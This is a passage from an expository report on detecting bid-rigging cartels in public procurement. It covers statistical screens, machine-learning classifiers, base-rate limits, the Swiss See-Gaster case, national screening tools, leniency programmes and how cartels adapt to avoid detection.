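Kawai and Nakabayashi identified more than 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. These firms won about 15,000 projects, 37% of the total. Some of those projects may not have been rigged, since a firm that colludes on some contracts may compete for others.

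A corrupt official could also produce these results by telling a favoured firm what its rivals have bid. The firm could then win narrowly again and again without any agreement among the bidders. This would still be worth investigating, but as bribery rather than a cartel.

### What tests without cost data can support

Chassang and colleagues assume little about costs or about what the firms know of one another, so a firm cannot explain away a failed test by pointing to an unmeasured cost, as it could with Bajari and Ye's tests. A test that honest firms rarely fail also avoids giving cartels a new threat to use against members who cheat. If an authority investigated every sudden fall in prices, for example, members could warn one another that cheating would start a price war and bring in the investigators, which would make the cartel more stable.

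A test that allows for almost any honest explanation will miss many cartels, because it flags only bidding that no honest explanation fits. Firms may also change their bids to hide collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi concluded that some Japanese firms did this after the authorities intervened.

A firm that fails such a test was not maximising its own profit from each tender, given what it knew. Collusion is one possible reason, but Chassang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others, and a badly run firm could fail by missing chances to profit. The tests also do not show which firms made an agreement or what they agreed. Imhof, who has worked at COMCO, and his co-authors argue that an authority needs grounds to suspect specific firms before it can raid them, and that tests of a whole market rarely provide those grounds. They prefer methods that flag individual tenders, because an investigator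 can then see which firms bid and where.

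## Training classifiers on past cartels

Economists chose the two thresholds in the older Swiss rule themselves. The rule worked fairly well in Ticino but not in See-Gaster or Graubünden. A computer can instead find the thresholds from many tenders that economists already believe were rigged or honest. The resulting model, called a classifier, estimates the probability that a new tender was rigged.

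### From proven cartels to a probability

*Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2018) uses a procedure that many later studies share. Huber and Imhof collected 483 tenders for Swiss road building and maintenance from four proven cartels. Of these, 300 dated from the cartel periods, when every bidder was colluding, and 183 from after the cartels had ended. For each tender they computed six measures of how the bids were spread, including the coefficient of variation and the relative distance, and added the number of bidders and the value of the contract.

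Next they trained models on a random 75% of the tenders, which means searching for the formula or rules that best separate the rigged tenders from the honest ones. A simple formula that they fitted to all 483 tenders shows how a model turns measures into a probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.51 − 0.47 × CV + 0.95 × G

Here p is the probability that the tender was rigged, CV is the coefficient of variation in percent, and G is the winner's lead relative to the usual gap between losing bids. The average rigged tender had a CV of 3.5 and a G of 2.2, which gives p = 88%. The average honest tender had a CV of 7.9 and a G of 1.0, which gives p = 22%.

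Their main models were more flexible. One started with many measures and dropped those that did not help. The other averaged three methods, including a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts tenders by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the coefficient of variation is below 5%. Because each tree uses a different random sample of tenders and measures, averaging the trees' predictions cancels out many of their individual errors.

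Huber and Imhof tested the models on the remaining 25% of the tenders and repeated the training and testing 100 times with different random splits. The first model was right 82% of the time and the second 83%. Calling every tender rigged would have been right 62% of the time.

When the second model flagged every tender with at least a 50% estimated probability of being rigged, it caught 88% of the rigged tenders but also flagged 24% of the honest ones. With a threshold of 70%, it caught 80% of the rigged tenders and flagged 14% of the honest ones. An authority can choose the threshold according to how many false positives it has time to check.

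A more complicated model is not always more accurate. Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, trained several models on 1,057 tenders from the Ticino, See-Gaster and Graubünden cases. Their random forest was right 79% of the time and their best combination of methods 81%. A single decision tree that only checked whether the coefficient of variation was below 5.3% was right 80% of the time.

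### Bids from outsiders

These models work less well when honest firms bid against the cartel, because the extra bids widen the spread. Wallimann and colleagues therefore computed the measures for every possible subgroup of three or four bids. In the road-resurfacing tender with the outsider's bid of 125, the five bids form ten subgroups of three and five of four. The coefficient of variation is 8.2% for the whole tender, but 4.3% for the subgroup of four cartel bids and 0.9% for the subgroup of three cover bids.

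The model receives the mean, median, minimum and maximum of each measure across the subgroups, so nobody has to know beforehand which firms are colluding. Some honest bids will be close together by chance, especially in large tenders, so the model has to learn how low a minimum must be to be unusual.

Wallimann and colleagues compared the subgroup method with Huber and Imhof's measures on tenders from See-Gaster and Graubünden. When every bidder belonged to the cartel, both methods classified 81% to 83% of tenders correctly. When outsiders also bid, the subgroup method classified 67% to 84% correctly, depending on the sample, and Huber and Imhof's measures 61% to 77%.

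Both methods did worse as the outsiders' share of the bids grew. The subgroup method had not done so when the researchers added simulated honest bids to the Ticino tenders. A likely reason is that real cartels react to outsiders. The members in See-Gaster decided together which tenders to rig and which to compete for, so the bidding in some tenders from the cartel period may have been close to honest.

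Another approach is to classify groups of firms. In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) took groups of three firms that had bid together in at least three tenders and ignored everyone else's bids. They computed the measures for each tender, then summarised them across the group's tenders. Models trained separately for each country were right 92% to 95% of the time in Okinawa, 87% to 91% in Switzerland and 85% to 90% in Italy. The Italian result is notable because the auctions there used the average of the bids, not just the lowest, to decide who won.

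### Borrowing a model from another country

An authority that has proved few bid-rigging cases has little data to train a model on and may want to use one trained abroad. Collusion usually brings bids closer together, but the normal spread of bids differs between countries. Imhof and Wallimann therefore suggest looking for a change in the spread, such as a halving of the median coefficient of variation, instead of applying one country's threshold in another.

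Imhof and colleagues tried to make a model that transfers better by letting it use related tenders. Their graph neural network treats each tender as a point and links it to others with similar bidders. The strength of a link is

(bidders in both tenders ÷ bidders in either tender) × exp(−(t₁ − t₂)² / λ)

where t₁ and t₂ are the dates of the tenders and training sets λ, which controls how quickly the link fades with time. If firms A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in another on the same day, the strength is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The network blends each tender's measures with those of its neighbours before classifying it. A rigged tender whose bids happen to look honest can therefore still be flagged if the same firms' other tenders look suspicious.

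Imhof and colleagues trained the network on seven markets from Switzerland and Okinawa and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on every market. It was right 91% of the time on average, compared with 76% for a combination of methods like Huber and Imhof's. But they chose the network's settings by comparing results on the test markets, so it would probably be less accurate on a new market. Other settings gave averages as low as 79%.

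Adding Brazil, Finland and Sweden lowered the average to 84%, with 69% to 73% in the three new markets. In Finland the network flagged 98 of 310 honest tenders as collusive. It also did poorly on the American milk tenders, where collusion had barely changed the spread of bids. In California, where nobody has proved a cartel, it classified 94% to 99% of road tenders as honest. This is reassuring, though a model that misses most cartels would also classify most tenders as honest.

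### Seventy-three cartels in seven countries

All these methods need the losing bids, which most public databases leave out. In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could detect cartels without them. They matched court records on 73 cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden with public contract data from 2004 to 2021. This gave them 6,548 contracts that cartel members won during the cartels and 9,068 that the same firms won afterwards.

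Their measures included the number of bids, the price relative to the buyer's estimate, the use of subcontractors and joint bids, and the number of buyers and product markets a firm won contracts with or in. They also checked the first digits of contract prices against Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The model also used each firm's size and sector.

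Trained and tested on a single cartel, such models were right 93% to 97% of the time. The random forest trained on all the cartels did worse, especially on cartels and countries it had not seen:

| Test contracts | Right overall | Honest contracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random contracts from the same 73 cartels | 84% | 12% |
| Cartels left out of training | 72% | 43% |
| Countries left out of training | 69% | 20% |

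Training on a single cartel is easier because the model only has to recognise one way of colluding. Different cartels can leave opposite signs. A cartel that suppresses bids may leave tenders with a single bidder, while one that relies on cover bids may produce unusually many bids. Fazekas and colleagues' model rated both extremes as suspicious.

In a test on one cartel, the model can also use differences that have nothing to do with collusion. Suppose the salt suppliers Alder and Birch rigged tenders until 2012 and then competed. If the towns also changed their tendering rules in 2012, a model could separate the two periods by the effects of the new rules, which would not help it find the next cartel. The same problem probably inflates the 84% figure to a lesser degree, since the model had already seen other contracts from the same cartels. When the researchers removed information available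 before bidding, such as the firm's sector, accuracy fell to between 74% and 78%.

The 72% is closest to what an authority would get when looking for an unknown cartel. The 69% for new countries is weaker than it looks, because by the study's counts, a rule that called every contract honest would have been right 63% of the time, averaged across the seven countries. Given one rigged and one honest contract from a new country, the random forest would score the rigged one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

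### How many flags are right

The share of a model's flags that are correct depends on both its accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of all tenders that are rigged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the rigged tenders and 80% of the honest ones. It flags 230 tenders, of which 40 are rigged and 190 are honest, so only 17% of its flags are correct.

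In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of rigged tenders that the model flags and f the share of honest tenders that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

| Per 1,000 tenders | Rigged and flagged | Honest and flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rigged | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 30% rigged | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 50% rigged | 400 | 100 | 80% |

The studies tested their models on data in which collusion was common. Rigged tenders made up 62% of Huber and Imhof's data, 42% of the contracts in the 73-cartel study were rigged, and Imhof and Wallimann built their sample so that half the groups were collusive. If a model classified 90% of both collusive and competitive groups correctly, and kept that accuracy in a market where 5% of groups collude, only 32% of the groups it flagged would be collusive.

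A stricter threshold helps somewhat. With a threshold of 80%, Huber and Imhof's second model caught about three-quarters of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the honest ones. If 5% of tenders were rigged, about 28% of its flags would be right. Fazekas and colleagues' model wrongly flagged 43% of honest contracts when tested on unseen cartels. If 5% of those contracts were rigged, at most 11% of its flags would be right, even if it caught every rigged contract.

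Nobody knows the base rate of collusion in a market that no authority has investigated. In principle, an economist could estimate it from the share of tenders flagged, but only if the model makes errors at the same rate in the new market. Wallimann and Sticher's data suggest that it may not. Their random forest wrongly flagged about 19% of the honest tenders in its tests, but it flagged only 8.5% of 1,206 tenders from the Swiss Federal Railways. At the test error rate, it would have flagged about 19% of the railway tenders even if all of them were honest. Wallimann and Sticher saw no sign of a large cartel and accepted that the flags might be false positives.

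Fazekas and colleagues applied their model to about 3.3 million contracts and concluded that roughly a third may have gone to colluding firms. The average score was 44%, close to the 42% share of rigged contracts in the training data. A model with little useful information about a contract tends to predict the average of its training data. The estimate may therefore reflect the training data more than how common cartels are.

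Flags are much more reliable when they recur among the same firms. Suppose that 1,000 groups of firms have each bid together in ten tenders, that 50 of the groups rigged all ten and that the rest rigged none. An authority investigates any group with at least seven flags. If the model classifies each tender correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a colluding group has an 88% chance of reaching seven flags and an honest group less than 0.1%. The authority would investigate about 44 colluding groups and one honest one, so 98% of its targets would be colluding. If 30% of the groups colluded instead of 5%, nearly all of its targets would be.

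But errors are often not independent. Suppose one honest group in twenty buys asphalt from a shared plant, and this leads the model to flag 80% of that group's tenders. About 42 more honest groups would then reach seven flags, and only about half of the authority's targets would be colluding. The rule would also miss many cautious cartels. A group that rigs five of its ten tenders has about an 11% chance of reaching seven flags.

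In the railway data, Wallimann and Sticher found two firms that had bid together in four tenders, three of them flagged. A few such pairs are likely to appear by chance among more than 2,000 firms, and the researchers described the results as far from striking. They still thought the two firms were worth watching in future tenders.

### Cartels that nobody caught

A classifier can be trained only on cartels that authorities have discovered, and Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge that the more sophisticated ones may never be among them. Suppose half of all cartels submit crude cover bids, which the model flags 80% of the time, and the other half imitate honest bidding so well that the model flags them only 20% of the time. If authorities have caught only crude cartels, the model will appear to catch 80% of rigged tenders in tests but will actually catch 50%. If 5% of tenders are rigged, 12%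 of its flags would be correct, not the 17% implied by the tests.

The way authorities find cartels can bias the data used to train classifiers. COMCO opened the See-Gaster case largely because of an earlier statistical screen, and the tenders from that case then helped to train later models. If authorities find more cartels this way, classifiers will increasingly learn from the kind of cartel that screens already catch. Cases that begin with a confession help correct this, since a member can reveal a cartel whose bids looked normal.

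The labels can also be wrong. Most studies treat a cartel's members as honest once the authority has intervened, but some firms keep colluding. In Okinawa, Japan's competition authority investigated only the market for the largest contracts. Imhof and colleagues also labelled tenders from before the investigation in three markets for smaller contracts as rigged, citing a previous model that had flagged most of them. In the market for the smallest contracts, their network flagged 36 of the 143 tenders they had labelled honest, and they suggested that collusion there had continued after the investigation. If so, the network correctly flagged some mislabelled tenders. But the evidence of continued collusion also comes from a classifier, so it is weak support for the network's accuracy.

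Tenders labelled as rigged may in fact be honest. Fazekas and colleagues counted as rigged every contract that a convicted firm won during the cartel, whatever the product, because matching contracts more strictly to the court records often left almost none. In Sweden, the courts found only separate local agreements, but Imhof and colleagues labelled every tender from two regions between 1995 and 2000 as rigged. Some of the errors in these studies are therefore labelling errors, which can lower a model's measured accuracy and teach it to treat honest bids as suspicious.

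### Explaining a flag

An investigator who acts on a flag may have to explain it to a judge. The one-question decision tree makes this easy, because the investigator can say that the bids were closer together than in most honest tenders. Defence lawyers can then argue that the firms had similar costs, and an economist can check whether they did.

It is hard to see why a forest of 1,000 decision trees gives a particular firm a high score. Fazekas and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to their forest's predictions and how the predicted risk changed as one input varied. They found, for example, that firms winning contracts in very few product markets received high scores, which could mean that a cartel had divided the markets or that the firms were specialists. Their method shows which patterns went with past cartels, but not why a particular firm bid as it did, and they accept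 that a legal case needs more direct evidence.

The graph neural network's results are even harder to explain, because a tender's score depends partly on other tenders with similar bidders. In one Swiss market with only 17 firms, the network flagged 18 of the 38 honest tenders. Imhof and colleagues suspect that it did so because the bidders were so similar to those in earlier rigged tenders. A firm that had stopped colluding could reasonably object that the network had flagged it for its past conduct.

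## Turning a statistical flag into a case

An investigator with a list of suspicious tenders still has to find evidence that a court will accept. The Swiss competition commission, COMCO, did this in the road-building case of See-Gaster, a region in the canton of St. Gallen. According to the OECD, it was the first case to start from a statistical analysis.

### From 282 tenders to six firms

COMCO began work on a screening tool in 2008 to depend less on leniency applicants and whistleblowers. According to *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017), the tool had to work without data from the firms, since requesting it could alert a cartel. The canton's yearly lists of contracts named only the winners, but its officials could supply the bid-opening records for 282 of about 400 road contracts. These 282 contracts, from 2004 to 2010, made up about 95% of the total value and drew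 1,491 bids from 138 firms.

The researchers calculated the coefficient of variation and the relative distance for each tender. Neither measure shifted clearly during the seven years, as it might have if a market-wide cartel had started or stopped. Bids were closer together when the canton invited a few firms (a coefficient of variation of 5.8%) than when anyone could bid (8.1%), but this was only a weak sign of collusion.

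Such averages could hide a cartel that rigged only some tenders. The researchers therefore used the older Swiss rule, which combines the two measures. They set its limit for the coefficient at 6%, the average for the rigged tenders of a loosely organised cartel in Aargau. The rule flagged 80 tenders, or 38 with stricter limits of 3% for the coefficient and 1.3 for the relative distance. Under both sets of limits, the same 17 firms had bid in at least a tenth of the flagged tenders.

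The researchers then counted how often each pair of the 17 firms had bid in the same flagged tenders. One firm, for example, had bid in 17 of them and faced the same rival in 16. The counts pointed to two groups, with the stronger pattern in a group of six firms. Four of the six had won flagged contracts in only one region, where the group had won all but one or two of the 21 flagged tenders. Hills partly cut the region off from the rest of the canton, and only six firms based there specialised in road building, so a cartel would have faced little outside competition. Tenders in the region were about as large as elsewhere and drew about as many bids, so differences in contract size or number of bids did not explain the pattern.

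Finally, the researchers looked for signs that the six firms were taking turns. They rescaled each tender so that the lowest bid was 0 and the highest was 1:

rescaled bid = (bid − lowest bid) / (highest bid − lowest bid)

In the earlier road-resurfacing example, bids of 100, 108, 109 and 110 become 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, while the more spread-out bids of 100, 103, 109 and 118 become 0, 0.17, 0.5 and 1. In the region's flagged tenders, the group's losing bids were almost never below 0.4. This adds little evidence of collusion, because the researchers had chosen these tenders for their large gaps between the winner and the losers. They also found that when any two of the firms bid in the same tender, each won about as often as the other. Choosing the tenders this way did not guarantee that result, but evenly matched honest firms could also produce it.

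### What the raids added

COMCO's staff opened an investigation on 15 April 2013 and began searching the firms' premises the next day. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's judgment *B-6808/2016* (2025) records that investigators told the firms at the start of the searches that they could still apply for leniency. Two large builders applied, first Implenia and then Walo. In October, COMCO extended the investigation to two more firms and searched them too.

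WEKO (2016), a press release from COMCO under its German initials, describes the scheme. Eight firms kept up-to-date lists of upcoming road and civil engineering projects. At regular meetings, each said which projects it wanted. If they agreed on a winner, the others submitted higher bids. They influenced several hundred tenders this way between 2002 and mid-2009.

The screen had given COMCO a region, a group of suspects and a reason to search. The documents and confessions showed that the firms had met and agreed, which no analysis of bids could have established. They also showed that the cartel had eight members, while the screen had picked out six firms. The cartel had also rigged private contracts, which the screen missed, and worked in two districts of neighbouring Schwyz, outside the one canton that the data covered. It stopped in mid-2009, within the period that the data covered, but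 the researchers had seen no break in the bids.

COMCO fined the firms about 5 million francs in total in 2016. The first firm to confess paid nothing and the second paid a reduced fine. Both had confessed only after the raids, so detection prompted the confessions. American officials who wanted to raise the risk of detection had argued that it would.

The firms challenged the statistics once they could defend themselves. Four of them submitted a report by the consultancy Swiss Economics, where Rutz, who had helped develop the screen, was working by 2017. The report argued that something other than collusion must have changed the firms' bidding, and that any agreement had probably ended in March 2008, not June 2009. One of the four, Hagedorn, also complained in court that it could not follow COMCO's economic analyses. The judges also considered other evidence, including handwritten notes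 on a project list from a meeting in April 2009, which they compared with what the firms did afterwards. The court ruled on Hagedorn's appeal (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *B-6844/2016*, 2025) and another firm's on the same day in November 2025. Both judgments have since gone to the Federal Supreme Court, so the case was still open more than twelve years after the raids.

COMCO has since opened other large construction cases. In November 2025 it began an investigation in the canton of Jura, which it extended in February 2026 to a total of 20 firms and more than 150 tenders. It is also investigating 22 firms in neighbouring Neuchâtel. Oderbolz and colleagues list both cases in an article on screening but do not say whether a screen or a tip led to either, so neither can count as a success for screening.

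### Tools in use and the cases they have produced

Several authorities now run screens, but few can point to a penalty that began with one.

| Tool or inquiry | What began the cases | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, See-Gaster | A screen | Fines, still under appeal |
| Mexico, medicine purchases | A buyer's complaint | Fines, upheld in 2015 |
| South Korea, BRIAS | Screens, at least in part | 10 or 16 cases, depending on the count |
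| Brazil, Cérebro | Screens, and possibly a buyer's tip | Raids and open proceedings |
| UK, tool for public buyers | None reported | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| UK, BRIT | Screens | Leads, but no decision |

The Mexican Institute of Social Security, which buys medicines for public hospitals, complained about its tenders for insulin and intravenous solutions between 2003 and 2006. Mexico's competition authority found that different firms had won at identical prices, had taken turns winning and had ended up with similar market shares. When a new competitor entered, prices fell and began to vary. The authority fined four drug companies, including Baxter and Eli Lilly, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2015. The authority also had evidence that the companies' representatives knew each other, travelled together and communicated, but the case relied unusually heavily on the statistics, which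 served as the main evidence rather than as a way of finding the cartel.

**South Korea.** The Korea Fair Trade Commission has run its Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS) since 2006. BRIAS collects tender records from public buyers and scores each tender on signs such as few bidders or a large gap between the winning and losing bids. At first, so many tenders scored highly that officials struggled to choose which to investigate, but they had improved the system by 2018. The OECD counted 16 cases that the commission investigated and punished using BRIAS between 2007 and 2021, 13 of them from 2018 onwards. The CMA reported in 2026 that BRIAS had helped identify 10 cases over eight years. The two counts must measure different things, and the CMA's may leave out cases in which BRIAS only supported an existing suspicion. Either way, BRIAS accounts for a small part of Korean enforcement,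 since A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) records 18 Korean bid-rigging decisions in 2025 alone.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, uses a system called Cérebro ("brain") to search procurement data for suspicious bidding and for documents that share wording or hidden file details. Its best-known case concerns firefighting services. The CMA credits Cérebro with prompting an investigation of 14 companies over more than 500 tenders. But in the OECD's account of what appears to be the same case, a public buyer first noticed that two bidders had given the same email address. CADE then screened the tenders in which the linked firms had bid, screened further tenders involving their competitors, and used the results to get a warrant for raids on 14 companies. If the OECD is right, the screen helped build the case but did not discover the cartel. In 2025, CADE also opened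 proceedings against 16 companies and 15 individuals over public engineering works, based partly on Cérebro's results. The OECD and the CMA report no final penalty in either case.

Other authorities make similar claims that are hard to check. Spain's authority says its tool classifies bids correctly at least 90% of the time, but that figure measures accuracy on known cases, not how many cartels it has found. The CMA writes that Portugal's authority has uncovered cartels in security services and high-voltage cables since gaining access to the national procurement database in 2018, but the CMA does not say that a screen found them.

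### The British tool and its critic

In 2017 the CMA released Screening for Cartels, a free program that public buyers could download and run on their own tender records. It ran twelve tests on the pattern of bids, their prices, and signs in the files that one person had written several bids, then combined the results into a suspicion score. The CMA had buyers run the program themselves because of legal problems over who owned the procurement data and whether the CMA could obtain them.

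The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised the tool in a 2019 article. According to the OECD's summary, the criticism was that the CMA had chosen the tests and their weights from theory instead of training them on proven cartels, and that the scores took no account of how many firms were in the market or how they normally competed. Another objection was that the program could not learn from other buyers' tenders, because each buyer ran its own copy.

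The last point matters if, for example, the salt suppliers Alder and Birch have divided the ten towns between them and submit cover bids in each other's territory. Officials in a northern town see one contract a year, which the nearest supplier wins. Only someone with all ten towns' records would see that the two firms never take a contract from each other.

The CMA had stressed that a high score was a reason to "look again and ask questions", not proof of a cartel. This addresses the fear that buyers would treat the score as a verdict, but it does not answer Sanchez-Graells, because even a screen that only ranks where to look must rank well to be useful. If the weights are arbitrary, a buyer may spend time on honest tenders and feel reassured about rigged ones.

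Screens can help authorities rank cases when the data are good. CADE once received more complaints about petrol prices than it could investigate, but it had detailed price records for the whole country. For each city, it checked whether retail margins had risen over time, whether they rose as prices became more uniform, and whether they had diverged from the state average. Officials could then reject groundless complaints and concentrate on the few cities that looked suspicious.

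The CMA withdrew its tool in January 2020. Its replacement, the Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT), avoids one of the old tool's weaknesses because the CMA's own specialists run it. Pilots with three government departments, covering welfare, education and justice, have begun to produce leads, but by September 2026 the CMA had not reported a decision from any of them. The CMA had an interest in presenting the pilots favourably because it was asking ministers for wider access to data. BRIT still depends on whatever records each department keeps.

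### What an authority needs before it can act

Britain's central platform for contract awards does not collect losing bids. Without them, an investigator cannot notice that two firms never bid in the same tender. Portugal's central database includes every bid. In June 2026 Germany's economics ministry adopted a draft law that would let the cartel office screen procurement data without first suspecting anyone. Ireland is preparing a bill to give its competition authority access to such data.

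If one town records a bidder as "Alder Salt Ltd" and another as "Alder Salt Limited", a computer may treat them as two firms and miss signs that bidders have divided the market. Recording each bidder's tax or company number solves this. Without one, staff can use software that pairs similar names and check the doubtful matches themselves. Ownership details also help, since two apparent rivals may have the same owner.

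An authority needs people who can clean the data and people who know how cartels work. Imhof and colleagues found no automatic way to pick out the group in See-Gaster. They narrowed the table of meetings between firms step by step, then judged whether the result made sense for firms of different sizes. By 2022 the CMA's data and technology unit had almost 50 people, though they also did other work.

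**Legal grounds for a raid.** The OECD notes that an authority usually needs less evidence to open an investigation or search a firm than to punish it. In See-Gaster, COMCO's staff needed one presidium member's agreement to open the investigation. Brazilian judges normally grant search warrants only after a leniency application, so CADE's warrant in the firefighting case was exceptional.

The See-Gaster screen used strict conditions because a mistake could lead to a raid on an honest firm. If an authority relies on a screen to punish a firm, the OECD argues, it should explain its method and give the firm a chance to challenge it. The EU's courts took a similar view in a merger case. The European Commission had blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying on a different economic model from the one it had shown UPS, and the courts annulled the decision. UPS only had to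 show that it would have had a slight chance of defending itself better if it had seen the model the Commission used. A classifier that an authority cannot explain would be open to the same objection.

### How enforcement cases begin

The *Global antitrust enforcement report* gives a rough idea of how much authorities find for themselves. It classifies the enforcement actions of 2025 by how they began:

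| Complaint | Authority's own initiative | Leniency applicant | Whistleblower | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 25% | 11% | 3% | 29% |

Besides cartels, these figures include cases against dominant firms that abused their position and against manufacturers that dictated shops' prices. Rivals and customers often complain about such conduct, and leniency programmes are designed for cartels, so the figures probably understate the share of cartel cases that began with a confession.

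Screens also have no separate figure, and own-initiative cases can't stand in for one because an authority can open such a case after reading a newspaper article or finding a clue in another investigation. See-Gaster would count as an own-initiative case, but the firefighting case could go under complaints or own initiative, depending on whose account is right. Investigations lasted 948 days on average, so many of the 2025 actions probably began in 2022 or 2023. The newest tools could have contributed to only a few of them.

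## How cartels change their conduct to avoid detection

Cartel members can read about past cases, and some have hidden their records better, used leniency against their partners, or submitted bids that a screen is unlikely to flag. Customers and prosecutors also accuse some firms of coordinating through shared pricing software, which requires no meetings.

### Hiding records and meetings

The lysine producers met under the cover of a trade association, and other cartels stopped meeting in the United States after that case. A cartel can also have an outsider keep its records. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, organised and attended meetings for European makers of heat stabilisers, which keep plastics from breaking down when heated. It also collected and circulated their sales figures and kept the documents. The European Commission can raid a producer's offices in the EU but has no power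 to search an office in Switzerland.

AC-Treuhand sold no stabilisers, so it argued that the ban on cartels did not apply to it. The Commission had already fined the consultancy a symbolic €1,000 in 2003 for helping another chemicals cartel, and in 2009 fined it €348,000. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the 2009 decision, holding that a firm that knowingly helps a cartel achieve its aims can be liable even if it does not trade in the market. Keeping the documents in Zurich did not protect the producers, because one of them, Chemtura, confessed and received immunity.

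Phone messages are easier to destroy than paper files, and some apps delete them automatically. In January 2024 the American authorities revised their standard instructions to make clear that companies under investigation must preserve such messages. Later that year the European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning that a raid was under way.

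The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for obstructing a raid and up to 10% for the cartel itself. For the salt supplier Alder, with a turnover of £3.6 million, the maximum fines would be £36,000 and £360,000. If deleting messages would prevent a conviction, the smaller fine does not deter the company from doing so. A company that destroys evidence also risks a heavier cartel fine and the loss of leniency, but these matter only if the authority can still prove the cartel. Authorities can avoid this problem by penalising the person who deletes the messages. Morrison Foerster reports that the CMA has imposed its first civil penalties on individuals for concealing evidence during an inspection.

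Leniency also gives firms a reason to keep evidence. *Truth or dare* (2008), by the economics consultancy Oxera, points out that a firm with few records may get worse terms or fail to qualify for immunity, so it may keep documents it would otherwise destroy. A cartel can agree to write nothing down, but each member then has a private reason to break that rule, and the others cannot easily check whether it has.

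### Using leniency against partners

A leniency programme can make a cartel more stable, because a firm that has kept its evidence can threaten to use it. Suppose Birch warns Alder that it will go to the authority if Alder undercuts the agreed price of £72. Alder would gain £200,000 by cheating for a winter, but a fine at the 10% cap would cost it £360,000. If Alder believes the warning, it keeps to the agreed price even in the last winter of the cartel, when Birch can no longer retaliate with low prices.

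Birch has to be willing to carry out its threat to confess. Once Alder has cheated and the cartel has collapsed, Birch has no future cartel profits to protect. If it owed single damages in the confession game, it would pay 20 by confessing and 24 on average by staying silent, so Alder should believe the threat. If it owed treble damages of 60, it would pay less by staying silent, so the threat would not be credible. Capping the confessor's damages therefore makes the threat more credible.

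But Alder can protect itself by asking for a marker on the day it cuts its price. It then pays no fine, and Birch faces the full penalty. The threat of being reported holds a cartel together only if the cheat cannot reach the authority first or does not qualify for immunity, for instance because it coerced the others. This is another reason to give full immunity to the first firm to confess and to exclude as few firms as possible.

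In *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization*, Chang and Harrington (2009) acknowledge that some effects of leniency make collusion easier, but conclude that in most models fewer cartels form overall.

Results from early experiments mostly support leniency. Oxera reports that in Hinloopen and Soetevent's study, leniency led to fewer cartels, more defections and deeper price cuts by the defectors, but did not stop cartels from forming again after breaking up. In a study by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, prices under leniency were about the same as when collusion was impossible. Paying the first firm to report produced more cartels than any other policy they tried. Bigoni and colleagues later found rewards effective, so the design of a reward evidently matters a great deal. They also found that cartels were more stable under leniency, but attributed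 this to fear of low prices, not of a confession.

The known cases offer little sign that cartel members discipline each other by threatening to confess. When Andreas wanted to discipline the lysine producers, he threatened to flood the market instead. This is weak evidence that threats to confess are rare, because a cartel held together by them would be less likely to come to light. After the EU's 2002 reform, confessions made before an investigation rose sharply, which shows that leniency breaks some cartels, or at least exposes them. The risk that it stabilizes a few others does not outweigh this benefit.

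A firm may also confess in order to damage a rival. Oxera describes how Virgin Atlantic reported an arrangement with British Airways over fuel surcharges and escaped a fine, while British Airways was fined £121.5 million in Britain and $300 million in the United States. Virgin benefited from its rival's fines whether or not it wanted them, though both airlines still faced lawsuits from passengers. An authority has little reason to care about a firm's motive if the evidence is true. But the firm may exaggerate its rival's part, so the authority needs documents or other witnesses to check the account.

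Firms may also confess only where they expect to be caught. A 2005 study by Andreas Stephan, cited by Oxera, found that nearly three-quarters of the cases the Commission opened after confessions under its 1996 rules had also been under investigation in the United States. The Commission may have learned from those confessions about cartels that were already collapsing.

**Repeat applicants.** In 2007 ABB avoided a potential fine of €215 million by reporting a cartel in gas-insulated switchgear, which is equipment for controlling electricity networks. The Commission had fined ABB nine years earlier for a cartel in heating pipes. In the United States, large car-parts makers repeatedly used Amnesty Plus, the discount for reporting a second cartel.

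Suppose a large firm belongs to two cartels, each with a 15% chance of discovery and a fine of 100. Without Amnesty Plus, its expected fines are 30. With Amnesty Plus, if an authority discovers only one cartel, the firm can report the other, pay no fine for it, and get 30% off the first fine. It then pays 70 if one cartel is discovered (a 25.5% chance) and 200 if both are (2.25%), so its expected fines fall to about 22. But a small firm that belongs to only one of the cartels now has a 28% chance of conviction instead of 15%, because the large firm may report it after being caught in the other cartel.

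Amnesty Plus therefore makes collusion cheaper for a firm that colludes in many markets and riskier for its partners. Whether it prevents more cartels than it encourages depends on whether small firms learn to refuse to collude with such firms. Chang and Harrington cite a calculation that leniency discounts in general lowered the average EU fine per cartel from €199 million to €123 million between 1998 and 2007.

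### Bidding to pass a screen

Firms can also read about screens, since economists have published most of them. A cartel that knows an authority looks for tightly grouped bids can spread out its cover bids. It can assign each contract to the member with the fewest jobs in hand, so that its rotation resembles competition, or occasionally let an outsider win. In See-Gaster, the members competed honestly for some tenders, but they may have done so because they could not agree on a winner rather than to mislead anyone.

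Many cartels do not change their conduct to avoid detection. In August 2026 an Oklahoma jury convicted an erosion-control company and two of its staff of a conspiracy that ran from 2017 to 2023. According to Morrison Foerster, the firms divided contracts by region and either submitted high bids or did not bid, much as cartels did decades ago.

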